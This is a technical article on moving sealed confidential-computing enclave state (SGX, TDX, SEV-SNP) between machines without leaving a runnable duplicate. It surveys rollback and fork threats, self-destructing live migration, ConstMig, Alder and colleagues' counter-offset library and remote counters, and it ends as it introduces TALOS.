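# Moving sealed enclave state between machines without leaving a duplicate

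## Sealed state, duplicates, and what counts as a move

Confidential computing is a set of processor features that let people run a program on a computer they do not control, without letting the computer's owner read or change the program's memory. Cloud customers use it for passwords, payments and private databases on rented machines. The processor can also give the program an encryption key for whatever it saves to disk. On Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), only one chip can produce that key, so the saved file is useless on any other machine, even if the file's owner has a good reason to move it there.

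Data centres often move running software between machines to repair one or to spread the load. For most software, a leftover duplicate merely wastes space, but a payment program that runs twice from one balance can spend the same coins twice, and a digital mind (a mind that runs as software) would become two minds. Whether a protected program can change machines without ever running on both depends partly on the hardware and partly on what counts as a move.

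### Shielded memory, and proof of what runs in it

On an ordinary computer, the operating system, the firmware and the hypervisor (the host software that runs virtual machines) have more power than an application. According to *Secure enclaves & Intel® SGX*, a guide from Fortanix, which sells confidential-computing software, those layers can read the application's secrets, change how it works and make copies of it on other machines.

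An enclave is a program, or part of one, that runs in memory the processor shields from all those layers. In SGX the operating system still loads the code, but the processor keeps a table of which protected page belongs to which enclave, and the memory hardware aborts any access from outside. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* that a host cannot take an encrypted page that belongs to one enclave and assign it to another, so SGX blocks the cloning of a live enclave together with its working memory. This protection does not cover cloning an enclave from its saved files.

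A confidential virtual machine applies the same shielding to a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) treats two designs as mature enough for production, Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP. TDX dates from 2021, and Intel calls each protected machine a trust domain. SEV-SNP has been on AMD's server chips since the third EPYC generation. It builds on two earlier AMD features, one that encrypts a virtual machine's memory and one that also encrypts its processor registers.

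This only helps a customer who can tell a real enclave from a fake one. So when an enclave loads, the processor hashes its initial contents into a fingerprint called the measurement, which is the same on any machine. Remote attestation gives the customer a signed statement, rooted in the processor, of what software is running on which platform. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key before sending any secrets. But attestation doesn't show how many copies of an enclave are running on a machine. As Wilde, Gruel and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Forking Way*, it distinguishes different programs and different machines, but two enclaves with the same code on the same machine have the same identity.

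### A file that opens on one chip

An enclave's memory is lost when the application closes or crashes, or when the machine shuts down. Any state that must survive has to be saved to disk, and the disk belongs to the host. Sealing means encrypting the saved state with a key that only the same program on the same processor can derive. According to Intel's introduction for developers (2016), the key comes from secrets that the factory stores in the processor's fuses, one of which Intel itself does not know. The processor combines that secret with the identity of the program. Developers may use the identity of the software's publisher instead, so that an updated version can read old files, but the key still depends on the chip's secret.

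Suppose a wallet program on machine A seals a one-line file, "balance 100". The processor computes

key A = derive(secret of chip A, measurement of the wallet)

and the wallet encrypts the line with it. After a restart on A the inputs are the same, so the key is the same and the file opens. Now copy the file and the program to machine B. The measurement has not changed, because the program has not, but chip B has a different secret. The derivation gives a different key, and decryption stops with an error. The file is intact and the program is the right one. Only the chip is wrong.

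Sealing is meant to work this way, which is why migration needs an additional mechanism. To move the balance to B, the program on A must decrypt the file and re-encrypt its contents under a key that B can obtain. This new version can be opened on another chip, so the fuses no longer prevent duplicates, and the protocol that distributes the new key must prevent them instead. Moving the running memory of a confidential virtual machine presents a similar problem. AMD's security coprocessor manages a separate key for each virtual machine, so a host that simply copies the memory elsewhere copies only ciphertext.

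### What a hostile host can still do

The operator who carries out a migration runs the hypervisor, owns the disks and manages the network. Designers assume that the operator may be the attacker. The attacker can start and stop programs, launch as many instances as the machine has room for, give a program any outdated file, and record, delay, replay or discard any message. The attacker cannot break the ciphers or defeat the chip's own protections.

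Wilde and colleagues set those limits for SGX, and exclude side channels (leaks through timing or cache behaviour) and denial of service. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) sets nearly the same limits for AMD's design. Its threat model includes an attacker with full control of the hypervisor, but excludes availability, side channels, software bugs and invasive physical attacks. Excluding availability matters because an attacker can always cut the power, so no scheme can guarantee that an instance will be running, and a failed handover may leave none.

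Within those limits sealing still leaves two openings. A sealed file resists tampering, but nothing in it proves that it is the latest one. A rollback restarts a program from an older saved state as if it were the latest:

1. The wallet seals "balance 100", pays out 60 and seals "balance 40".
2. The host restarts it with the older file, and the wallet has 100 to spend again.

A fork is two running instances that continue from the same state:

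1. The host starts two instances of the wallet from the file "balance 100".
2. One pays 60 to Ann while the other pays 60 to Bob.

Wilde and colleagues write an honest history as s1 = f(s0, i1) followed by s2 = f(s1, i2), where each s is a state and each i an input. Rollback and fork attacks both produce f(s0, i2), a state in which the first input never happened. This version runs alone after a rollback and alongside s1 in a fork. Rollback can therefore happen without a second instance, which matters for anything that keeps backups. But once the program is running on the destination, an old file left on the source (the machine that the program leaves) is what an attacker needs to make a fork.

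The usual defence against rollback is a monotonic counter, a protected number that can only go up. Before each save, the program raises the counter and writes the new value into the sealed file. On restart, it compares the two. If the file holds 7 and the counter is at 8, the file is stale and the program rejects it. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (Alder, Kurnikov and colleagues, 2018) reports that SGX was designed to give each enclave up to 256 such counters, but the hardware and firmware of a single machine maintain them.

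Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues (2017), in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, found two problems with this defence. If the server crashes after the counter has gone up but before the new file is safely stored, an honest restart looks exactly like an attack. The counter also stays on the old machine when the program moves, so they concluded that a migration would need a trusted party's help.

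Counters also do little against clones, because two instances that start from the latest file both pass the check. Briongos and colleagues examined 72 SGX applications and found 14 open to cloning. Three of the 14 had a counter that stopped rollback. Seven never sealed any state, so they could not be rolled back but could still be cloned. The blockchain protocol Proof of Luck is an exception. It reserves every counter on the machine when it starts, which prevents clones from starting but also leaves no counters for other applications. This defense is unavailable in the cloud, where SGX enclaves cannot use hardware counters.

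The same team built CloneBuster, a detector that lets an enclave check for a copy of itself by measuring contention in the processor's cache. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, reached 0.99. Because machines don't share a cache, the method can't detect a copy running on another machine.

### Copy first, disable afterwards

*Live Migration of Virtual Machines* (Clark, Fraser and colleagues, 2005) describes how to move an unprotected virtual machine between hosts. The source sends memory pages while the virtual machine keeps running, then repeatedly resends the pages that have changed. It then suspends the machine and sends what is left. Both hosts now hold a complete, suspended copy, and the source's copy counts as the real one, ready to resume if anything fails. The destination reports that it has everything, and the source acknowledges. That acknowledgement is the commit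 point, after which only the destination may run the virtual machine and the source may discard its copy. A game server moved this way was down for 60 milliseconds.

The duplicate is deliberate, so that at least one host has a usable image at all times. It is also unavoidable, because sending data over a network leaves the original in place until something overwrites it. (Physically moving the disk avoids this, but a sealed file on that disk will not open on the other machine.) Clark and colleagues could rely on the source to discard its copy because they assumed honest hosts, but a hostile host can keep it. For a program that must have only one runnable copy, a move therefore has to mean a transfer after which the old copy can no longer run, whether or not its bytes still exist.

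It is easy to confuse this with stronger or merely different demands. Three are worth keeping apart:

- The at-most-one rule: no more than one instance can run at any moment, even after an error.
- Exclusive decryption: no second machine can decrypt the state.
- Full erasure: no encrypted bytes of the old state remain anywhere.

Exclusive decryption is not enough to enforce the at-most-one rule, because an SGX machine will run as many identical enclaves as its resources allow, and all of them derive the same sealing key. The rule can also hold without exclusive decryption. After a transfer, the source can still derive its old sealing key from its fuses and open its old files, but the rule holds if the program then finds a record that it has already moved, and stops. The rule then depends on that record and on whether the host can roll it back.

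Nobody can prove full erasure to an outsider, though people tend to demand it. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare a ciphertext to a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe has given up its contents, even if the key turns up later, but someone who returns a digital ciphertext may have kept an equally good copy. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf (2019), in *Proving Erasure*, make the same point about servers, which cannot prove that they kept no backup because copying ordinary information leaves no trace. A dishonest host could make a backup, wipe its disks, and then send any certificate that an honest host could send. Attestation can show that an enclave runs code that wipes its own memory, but it cannot show that the host didn't copy the ciphertext off the disk or the network beforehand.

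Two lines of research look like exceptions. The first is proofs of secure erasure, in which a device convinces a verifier that it has overwritten its memory. The classic versions fail if the device can get an accomplice to compute the proof. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) tolerates an accomplice if the device's link to it is relatively slow, but links within a data centre are generally fast. Even a valid proof covers only that device's memory, not copies sent elsewhere before the erasure.

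The other exception relies on quantum states, which cannot in general be copied. Broadbent and Islam use this property to build ciphertexts whose deletion yields a checkable certificate. Kalai and Raizes (2026), in *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, have since removed the need for the customer to own quantum equipment, but the server still has to store a quantum state. The sealed files of today's enclaves are ordinary bits, and Kalai and Raizes restate that certifying the deletion of ordinary bits is impossible.

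A move does not require erasing the leftover ciphertext. If the at-most-one rule and exclusive decryption both hold, that ciphertext cannot start an enclave, no matter how many disks hold it. Data-disposal practice already relies on similar reasoning. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) describe cryptographic erase, which destroys the key and leaves the ciphertext in place, in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST. They add that it may be the only workable choice for cloud storage, where the data's owner cannot reach the physical disks. NIST (2025) kept the technique in the final version that September and expanded the guidance on which keys qualify.

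Destroying a key deletes the state encrypted under it only if every copy of the key is destroyed and the cipher holds for as long as the ciphertext survives. Coiteux-Roy and Wolf warn that an adversary can store a ciphertext until its encryption is obsolete, which would expose a secret late and could let an old instance of a program that must stay single start up decades afterwards. Destroying a sealing key is not enough, because the processor can derive it again on request. A migration scheme therefore needs either a separate key that exists only in protected memory, where the source can wipe it, or a record of departure that the host cannot roll back.

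### Circuits, firmware and measured software

How reliable such a rule is depends on what enforces it. The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold, and different parties can change different parts of it.

Circuits, which include the fuse secrets and the checks on memory access, are the most rigid part. Nobody can rewrite them after manufacture, so they are also hard to repair.

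Signed vendor firmware is code that the manufacturer can replace and that the processor loads only if the manufacturer has signed it. Much of TDX works this way. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes the TDX Module, which is responsible for the security of every trust domain, as software in a reserved range of memory. One loader verifies a second loader, which verifies and installs the module, and each piece has a security version number. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) contrasts this with AMD's approach, which has no central software monitor and relies on hardware mechanisms and a security coprocessor. For a move, the two approaches differ less than this contrast suggests, because the coprocessor also runs firmware, which *AMD SEV-SNP* counts among the things a customer has to trust.

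Measured software is ordinary code, from any author, whose hash appears in the attestation. The machine's owner can replace it, but that changes the hash, and whoever holds the keys can then withhold them.

The border between circuits and firmware is blurry in practice. x86 processors, including Intel's and AMD's, use microcode to break complex instructions into simpler steps. Borrello, Easdon and colleagues (2023) describe microcode as a layer of software beneath the instruction set. Manufacturers keep its details confidential and ship signed, encrypted patches for it. SGX depends on microcode, so Fortanix goes too far when it claims in its guide that hardware enforcement leaves no chance of a software bug getting around an enclave's isolation.

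In any migration design, it matters whether the rule that disables the old copy is in firmware or in measured software. A firmware rule applies to every guest on the machine, and the vendor can change it with an update. If the rule is in measured software, a customer can inspect it before any key is transferred, but it lasts only as long as the program's own record that it has migrated. SGX has no built-in way to retire an enclave permanently, so designs for existing SGX chips have to put the rule in measured software.

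## SGX live migration with self-destruction

*Secure Live Migration of SGX Enclaves on Untrusted Cloud* (Gu, Hua and colleagues, 2017) describes an early design for moving a running SGX enclave, in which the enclave's own code disables the old copy. Gu, Hua and colleagues built it on unmodified Intel laptops, trusting the processor and the enclave but none of the host's software.

The researchers started with virtual machines. A cloud customer may run several enclaves in one virtual machine, and even one enclave prevents the provider from live-migrating that machine in the usual way. The researchers also wanted migration to work without the customer's involvement, because a provider that shifts load all day cannot wait for the owner's approval each time. They consider a migration secure if every running state it leads to could also have occurred without it. Two wallets spending from one balance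 would violate this condition.

### Why the enclave writes its own checkpoint

In an ordinary live migration, the hypervisor copies the memory, but the processor blocks it from reading enclave pages. The operating system's only legitimate way to get an enclave page out is the swap instruction it uses when protected memory runs short. That instruction encrypts the page under a key that is unique to the processor and never leaves it. An operating system could swap out every page to get a complete image of the enclave on disk, but no other machine could load it.

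Only code inside the enclave can read the enclave's memory unencrypted. Gu and colleagues therefore give each enclave a control thread, an extra thread that handles migration and is otherwise idle. Their development kit inserts it when the programmer builds the enclave. During a move, the control thread hashes the memory in use, encrypts the data and the hash under a fresh random migration key, and writes the result to ordinary memory. The hypervisor can then transfer it like any other data.

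When an interrupt stops an enclave thread, the processor saves the thread's registers in a slot inside the enclave and increments a counter of the slots in use. No software, including the enclave itself, can read or write this counter directly. If the destination machine restored the wrong value, the thread would resume from the wrong registers, and an attacker who could choose the value could hijack the program.

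The processor reveals the counter each time a thread enters the enclave, so the entry code records it then and infers the current value from whether an interrupt has stopped the thread since. On the destination, untrusted software has to rebuild the counter by repeatedly entering the enclave and triggering interrupts. The control thread there tracks the counter in the same way and lets nothing run until the value matches the checkpoint.

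### Bringing every thread to a stop

A checkpoint is useless if the memory changes while the control thread is copying it. A normal program would ask the operating system to pause its other threads, but here the operating system may be under the attacker's control. Suppose account A holds 5,000 and account B holds nothing, and a worker thread is about to transfer the whole sum from A to B:

1. The control thread asks the operating system to pause the worker. The operating system returns "OK" and leaves the worker running.
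2. The control thread copies account A, which still holds 5,000.
3. The worker completes the transfer, so A now holds 0 and B holds 5,000.
4. The control thread copies account B, with its 5,000.

The checkpoint now contains 10,000. Encryption and hashing do not catch the error, because the control thread itself hashed the wrong total.

With two-phase checkpointing, the operating system no longer makes this decision. In the first phase, the control thread sets a global flag in enclave memory. Each worker thread has its own flag, which is "free" while the thread is outside the enclave and "busy" while it is working inside. The entry code checks the global flag. If it is set, the thread sets its own flag to "spin" and waits in a loop that changes no memory. A worker in a long calculation would not reach the entry code for some time, but timer interrupts stop it regularly, and the enclave's exception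 handler makes the same check.

The second phase, copying, begins only when every worker is either free or spinning. The enclave's layout fixes the maximum number of threads in advance, so the control thread knows how many flags to check and the operating system cannot add a worker that goes unchecked. The operating system can still prevent copying from starting by denying a busy worker processor time. This blocks the move, which the threat model permits, but does not corrupt the checkpoint.

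Several enclaves in one virtual machine will reach their quiet points at slightly different times. Gu and colleagues argue that this cannot produce an impossible combination of states as long as no enclave rolls back or forks. A stopped enclave looks the same to the other enclaves as a slow one. On the first version of SGX, the control thread cannot copy pages that are writable and executable but not readable, though such pages are rare.

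### From attestation to self-destruction

The handover then runs in this order:

1. The destination host starts a new enclave from the same program file. It has the code but none of the secrets.
2. The source's control thread remotely attests the new enclave, as the owner did when the program first started.
3. The two control threads set up an encrypted channel. The source opens only one, however many destinations request it.
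4. The host transfers the encrypted checkpoint and all the other data.
5. The source sends the migration key through the channel.
6. The destination decrypts the checkpoint, restores the memory, checks the interrupt counters and releases the worker threads.

The destination must also verify that the messages come from the real source. The program file contains a public key, and the source proves its identity with the matching private key, which the owner released to it after attesting it at launch. The destination cannot use remote attestation to verify the source, because it does not yet hold the private key it would need to talk to the attestation service.

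Step 5 is the commit point. In self-destruction, the global flag that the control thread set for the checkpoint stays set, so the workers stay in their empty loop forever. The enclave's memory remains in place until the host removes it. Because the workers had already stopped before the key left, both sides can never run at the same time. The host cannot clear the flag because it is in enclave memory. The host can kill the enclave and launch the program file again, but the new enclave will not have the secrets.

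For example, a client of a mail server might draft a message to a list of friends, remove Eve from the list, and then send it. Without self-destruction, a dishonest operator could migrate the server after the client drafts the message, let the old instance handle and acknowledge the removal, and route the "send" command to the new instance, where Eve is still on the list. Self-destruction prevents this because the old instance can no longer acknowledge anything once the new one is able to run.

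The migration key prevents a second restoration. The host can copy the encrypted checkpoint to any number of machines, but the key exists only in enclave memory, and the source sends it to only one attested enclave. Replaying the recorded traffic to another enclave fails because every channel has a new session key. If the operator cancels the move before step 5, the source deletes the migration key and resumes work, and the abandoned checkpoint can never be decrypted. Because the source sends the key last, a network failure during the long transfer does no harm, but a failure while the source is sending the key can leave no instance running.

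An optional shortcut slightly weakens this arrangement. Remote attestation takes at least two network round trips, so Gu and colleagues let the source send the key early to an "agent enclave" on the destination machine, which passes it on using local attestation when the virtual machine arrives. This is just as secure, as they claim, if the agent hands out each key only once, because local attestation cannot distinguish two enclaves that run the same code on the same chip.

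Backups need a different rule because restoring an old checkpoint on purpose looks exactly like a rollback attack. For example, an operator could restore a password-protected server after every three wrong guesses and never trigger its alarm. The encryption key for backups therefore comes from the enclave's owner, who must release it for each restoration and can log each restoration.

### What the move cost on two laptops

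Gu and colleagues migrated a virtual machine between two Dell laptops with Intel Core i7 processors and 8 GB of memory. The virtual machine had four virtual processors and 2 GB of memory, and its enclaves ran small image-compression or encryption programs with two worker threads each. The researchers repeated each experiment 50 times.

With up to four enclaves, each checkpoint took about 255 microseconds. Encrypting 20 KB of state with RC4 took about 200 of those. RC4 is an old cipher with known weaknesses, so it is a poor choice for a file that a hostile host may keep for decades. The team also tested AES, on a larger program. Moving a virtual machine with 64 enclaves took 4.7% longer than moving one that ran the same applications without enclaves, and added 3 milliseconds of downtime. With up to 32 enclaves, the move took about 2% longer.

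Those 3 milliseconds apply to the virtual machine, but the enclaves inside it are unavailable for longer. The guest operating system has every enclave write its checkpoint before the hypervisor begins its normal copying, and the workers then stay in their loops until the destination restores them. The rest of the virtual machine keeps running during the copying, so the migration is live for everything except the enclaves.

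### ConstMig and the pause for large enclaves

Pausing an enclave for the whole transfer matters more now that enclaves can be large. The first SGX chips had about 92 MB of usable protected memory, and current ones support up to 512 GB. Kumar, Panda and Sarangi timed the stop-and-copy method, in which a program halts, moves and restarts, in *ConstMig*. A 1 GB enclave took about 8 seconds and a 20 GB enclave took about 160 seconds.

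Pre-copy normally shortens the downtime during migration by sending memory while the program is still running at the source. After the first round, it resends only the pages that have changed, which the processor usually marks in the page table. Earlier researchers found that this marking worked for enclave pages on a desktop chip, but Kumar and colleagues found that recent Xeon server processors no longer mark enclave pages when the enclave writes to them.

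ConstMig therefore uses post-copy, in which the program starts at the destination with minimal state and the rest of its memory follows. The source pauses, and a library inside the enclave creates a master key, then encrypts the program's global variables and a map of its heap (the memory it allocates while running, usually most of the total). After attestation, the source sends the key and this small encrypted package. The destination then starts running the program while the heap arrives in the background.

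The difficulty is that the program may touch a page that has not arrived yet. The SGX driver would then supply a page of zeros, and the program would carry on with wrong data. Linux can intercept such accesses in ordinary memory but not in enclave memory, so ConstMig has two substitutes:

- The access tracker is a set of checks that a compiler tool inserts before each use of a heap pointer. If the page is missing, the library fetches it, decrypts it and verifies it.
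- The fault tracker is a modified SGX driver that triggers the same library. It needs no changes to the enclave's source code, but it has to signal the application and enter the enclave once for every 4 KB page.

The access tracker was 35% faster at restoring 4 KB and 93% faster at restoring 4 MB, so the team used it for the remaining tests. Its checks slow the program by 0.1% to 0.6% when no migration is under way.

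On two Xeon servers with a 1-gigabit link, ConstMig cut downtime by 77% to 96% compared with MigSGX, an earlier stop-and-copy system. The effect on total running time was smaller. A database index with 40 GB of data ran about 11% faster than under MigSGX when it moved once, but about 80% faster when it moved 16 times. Programs that access memory in scattered places benefit least because they often have to wait for pages. If every access needed a fetch over the network, the whole migration could take longer than stop-and-copy.

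ConstMig still protects against duplicates in normal operation. The source sends the master key once, and afterwards it may only encrypt and send pages. The enclave code allows each page to be saved once and restored once. When the last page has arrived, the library overwrites the source's memory with zeros and ends the program, which is closer to real self-destruction than leaving the source in a permanent loop.

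The procedure for failures undermines this. The destination confirms that it has received the key, and if the confirmation does not arrive, the source times out and resumes. A hostile host can therefore make the source resume after the destination has the key by discarding the confirmation. Kumar and colleagues reply that the destination would then be an empty new instance, because the source does not start saving the heap until the confirmation arrives. But in the main protocol, the source has by then already written its global variables, encrypted under the same master key, to memory that the host controls. Unless the source holds those back too, the host could deliver them to an enclave that has the key. A wallet that keeps its balance in a global variable could then run on both machines, at least until the new copy needed something from the heap. The timeout also contradicts the paper's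 rule that a source never resumes after it has released the key. Under that rule, which the main protocol follows, a failed move may lose the program.

### SGX as a product

Both systems are research prototypes, and Intel is phasing out SGX, the hardware they depend on. It has withdrawn SGX from desktop processors and now offers it only on server-class chips. In October 2026 Intel announced that its Diamond Rapids server chips, due in 2027, would be the last to include SGX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. It had previously said it had no plans to deprecate SGX on its Xeon Scalable line. Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s while it concentrates on TDX.

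Enclaves will therefore still need to move between machines for some years, if only for security maintenance. For some SGX fixes, Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* tells operators to shut down every enclave on the machine, update the security version and relaunch the enclaves. A program whose state exists only in enclave memory must first save that state or move to another machine.

### A rule that only enclave code enforces

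The processor has no record of the move and would run the source's workers again if the enclave's code let them leave their loop. The owner therefore has to judge whether the attested code is correct. Gu and colleagues exclude bugs in the enclave from their threat model, yet their control thread shares one memory space with the application it moves. A flaw that let an attacker overwrite the global flag or read the migration key would defeat the scheme, even if the flaw were in a part of the program unrelated to migration. The assumption that the enclave has no such bugs is much harder to accept for a program with gigabytes of state and a large code base than for a small payment enclave that an auditor can check line by line.

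The same team proposed new processor instructions to handle part of the migration. One, EMIGRATE, would freeze an enclave by making it non-executable and blocking all access to its memory, so a bug in the application could no longer interfere with the freeze. Others would re-encrypt the enclave's pages for transfer, and would work only on a frozen enclave. On the destination, a final instruction would verify the complete state and make the enclave runnable. Software would still choose the destination, because an enclave supplied by Intel would attest the other machine and agree on the migration keys with it. SGX never gained hardware support for migration.

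The security of even perfect enclave code depends on the chip it runs on. Gu's team assumed an attacker with physical access to everything outside the processor, including the memory modules. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel acknowledges that researchers who placed a device between processor and memory could work out some encrypted contents on server chips up to the Xeon 6.

A host can exploit a simpler weakness without a bug or special equipment. The flag that keeps the source enclave stopped is in volatile memory, so it is lost when the host kills the enclave. This is harmless if the program gets its secrets from its owner at every launch, but a program that has sealed its state to disk can restart from the old file while the migrated copy runs elsewhere. Neither prototype prevents this. Moving memory alone leaves the sealed files and counters behind, which is the problem Alder and colleagues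 set out to solve.

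## Moving SGX sealed data and counters

Alder and colleagues call an enclave's sealed files and counters its persistent state, and argue that nearly every real enclave has some. Even an enclave that stores its data on a remote service needs a local key and a counter to use that service safely.

Alder and colleagues' 2018 design moves only this persistent state. The enclave saves what it needs, stops, and starts again on the other machine. They wanted to combine this with the live memory transfer that Gu's team had built, but Gu's code was not public and was not written for Intel's standard development kit.

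### One wallet, two attacks

Alder and colleagues took their examples from two published systems. Teechan lets pairs of enclaves pay each other in cryptocurrency, and Hybster uses enclaves to keep replicated servers in agreement. Both are safe on one machine if they protect their saved state with a hardware counter, but they become unsafe if someone moves them without their counters.

The wallet program shows why. It accepts a saved file only if the file's version number equals the counter. Suppose the wallet has saved "balance 100, version 1" on machine A and restarted from that file. The counter on A is at 1, and machine B has no counter for the wallet yet. The host can now create a fork:

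| Step | Counter on A | Counter on B |
|---|---|---|
| The host moves the wallet's memory to B. | 1 | none |
| On B, the wallet pays 60 to Ann and saves "balance 40, version 1". | 1 | 1 |
| The host kills the stopped wallet on A and restarts it from "balance 100, version 1". | 1 | 1 |

The wallet on A compares 1 with 1, accepts the file and can pay 60 to Bob. Self-destruction does not prevent this, because its flag is lost when the enclave is killed. Alder and colleagues considered saving that flag permanently. That would block the attack, but the wallet could never move back to A, because a legitimate return would look just like a fork.

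The rollback needs a file that opens on both machines. Suppose the developer fixes only the sealing problem, by encrypting the wallet's files under a key that the wallet can request from a cloud key service on any machine. From the same starting point, the host does this:

| Step | Counter on A | Counter on B |
|---|---|---|
| On A, the wallet pays 60 to Ann and saves "balance 40, version 2". | 2 | none |
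| The host moves the wallet to B. | 2 | none |
| The host announces a shutdown, so the wallet creates a counter on B and saves "balance 40, version 1". | 2 | 1 |
| The host restarts the wallet on B from the old file, "balance 100, version 1". | 2 | 1 |

Only one wallet is running, but it has 100 to spend again. Machine A would have rejected the old file, because its counter had reached 2. Making files portable without making counters portable saves the owner's data, but it is in one way worse than having files that cannot move, because it lets the host roll back the state. A host that can repeat the rollback can achieve the same result as a fork.

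### What the authors required

Alder and colleagues set four security requirements:

- The enclave keeps every SGX guarantee that it would have if it could not move.
- The enclave moves only with the machine owner's authorization, and only to the correct destination.
- Nobody can fork the enclave's persistent state unless they could also fork the same enclave without migration.
- Nobody can roll that state back unless they could also do so without migration.

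The last two requirements are weaker than the at-most-one rule because they only require a migrated enclave to be no less safe than one that never migrates. An SGX host can already start two wallets from the latest sealed file on one machine, so a migration scheme can allow this and still meet all four requirements.

### The library, the migration enclave and the offset

The remedy has two parts. The developer links a migration library into the enclave, where it replaces Intel's sealing and counter functions with portable versions. Each machine also runs one migration enclave, inside a management virtual machine that never moves. The cloud provider gives every migration enclave a certificate during setup so it can recognise other machines in the same data centre. The developer cannot specify which of those machines are acceptable; Alder and colleagues left such policies to future work.

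To seal data, the library generates a random migration sealing key once in the enclave's lifetime and encrypts all the enclave's portable files under it. The chip's own sealing key protects only a small library file, which holds the migration sealing key and some bookkeeping data. During a move, the library has to send only the 128-bit migration sealing key, and the host can copy the encrypted files unchanged, whatever their size.

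Counters are harder, because a new counter on B starts from zero. The library could keep raising it until it matched the old one, but this would be slow. Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026), in *CVM-Store*, put the delay of an SGX counter at 60 to 250 milliseconds. At that rate a counter that stood at 10,000 would take between 10 and 42 minutes to rebuild. Heavy use also wears these counters out within days. Alder's library stores an offset instead:

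effective value = hardware counter + offset

On A, the wallet's effective value is 2 + 0 = 2. After the wallet moves to B, the value is 0 + 2 = 2, so the file "balance 40, version 2" is still valid. The next save raises the hardware counter to 1 and produces version 3. The old file "balance 100, version 1" can never match again.

A complete move runs in this order:

1. The application tells the library to migrate and names the destination.
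2. The library attests the migration enclave on A, stops the wallet's further operations and marks its own file as frozen.
3. The library tells Intel's counter service to delete the wallet's counters on A, and waits until the service confirms that they are gone.
4. The library gives the migration sealing key and the effective counter values to the migration enclave on A.
5. The migration enclaves on A and B attest each other and check each other's certificates. A then sends the data over an encrypted channel.
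6. The migration enclave on B passes the data to an enclave with the same measurement as the source, which sets up its counters and offsets.
7. B confirms, and the migration enclave on A deletes its copy of the data.

Step 3 prevents two live copies. The frozen mark alone cannot, because it is in a file on the host's disk and the host can supply an older version without the mark. That older file still opens on A, and the library recovers the migration sealing key from it. But the file refers to counters that no longer exist, so the first counter operation returns an error and a correctly written wallet stops. The host cannot create a replacement counter under the old identifier, because each identifier includes a random number. The wallet can still return to A later, with new counters.

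### Enclaves that step 3 does not stop

The deletion protects only enclaves that use counters. The library has no counter of its own, so if the enclave has none either, A has no way to detect that an old, unfrozen library file is out of date. The enclave can then run on both machines. This doesn't violate the third requirement, because a host could already fork such an enclave without moving it.

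A clone can also keep running after a migration. Suppose the host starts two wallets on A from the same file and migrates one. The other still has the key and the balance in memory, and continues until it next uses a counter. If it checks the counter before every payment, it stops before paying anyone, but if it uses the counter only when saving, it can make a payment first. *No Forking Way* (2023) reports that clones could still fork a real application, BI-SGX, after researchers had proposed counters to fix its rollback flaw.

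The recovery procedure may also leave a duplicate. After an error, the migration enclave on A keeps the data until someone resolves the problem or selects another destination. But if the only error was a lost confirmation from B, the wallet is already running on B. Sending the same data to a third machine would create a second wallet with a valid key and its own working counters. Alder and colleagues state that the migration enclave sends the data to only one destination, but they do not explain how it would distinguish a failed delivery from a lost confirmation.

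### Half a second per move

Alder and colleagues ran each operation 1,000 times and compared it with Intel's original function. Incrementing a counter took 12.3% longer on average, and reading one took no measurably longer. Sealing was slightly faster because the library already has its key in memory, so the processor doesn't have to derive one.

Moving an enclave added 0.47 seconds to the migration of its virtual machine. The team had hoped to add at most a tenth of the migration time, which is usually on the order of seconds. They met this goal only for virtual machines that take about five seconds or more to migrate.

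The migration enclave has 217 lines of code and the library 940, excluding Intel's libraries. This is little enough code for an auditor to read in full. Developers mostly have to change function names. However, the application must cooperate, because someone has to tell it that a move is coming.

### The missing counters on servers

Current servers do not offer the counters that this design deletes and recreates. Intel built SGX counters in software rather than in the processor, as Cen and Zhang describe in *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel® Software Guard Extensions Platform Services*. An Intel enclave kept all the counters in a database and calculated a hash over it after every change. It stored the hash in replay-protected memory belonging to the Converged Security and Management Engine (CSME), a small separate computer in the chipset. If the enclave found the database corrupted,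 it started a new one, and every counter on the machine was lost.

According to Intel, enclaves on server hardware cannot use this service, and version 2.9 of its Linux development kit removed it from all Linux machines, including desktops. Only the Windows version kept the counter functions. A member of Intel's support staff said on the company's forum that Intel removed the service from Linux because servers were the biggest market for SGX and almost none had a CSME, not because of a security flaw. As of 2024, Alder's published code had not changed since February 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects.

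Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)* mentions that some cloud providers use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip, for counters. But the same support employee wrote that SGX never had a secure path to a TPM. The host relays messages between the enclave and the TPM, so it could return an old counter value unless the enclave can authenticate the TPM's reply.

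The other replacement is a counter on somebody else's machine. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017), for example, spreads a counter service over several processors. Confidential virtual machines also need a remote counter, because they have no local counters either. Sommer and colleagues found that existing services of this kind add 1 to 76 milliseconds each time a program advances its state. Their own system can save time by grouping many writes under one counter update, but a crash can then return the program to the last completed group.

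An external counter does not have to move, so the rollback on B no longer occurs. Step 3 no longer applies either, because there is no counter on A to delete. Alder and colleagues note that an enclave using ROTE would still have to transfer the keys that identify it to the service. The source has those keys too, so if the host copies the latest file back to A, the file will match the shared counter there as well. The counter service therefore has to withdraw the source's access when the program moves. Sommer and colleagues similarly conclude that whoever runs the counter must also verify which instance may receive the storage keys and resume.

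### TALOS and proof of execution

In Alder's design, the source gives up its counters before anyone knows whether the new copy works. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called TALOS that reverses that order, ending the source only after the destination has proved that it restored the program correctly.

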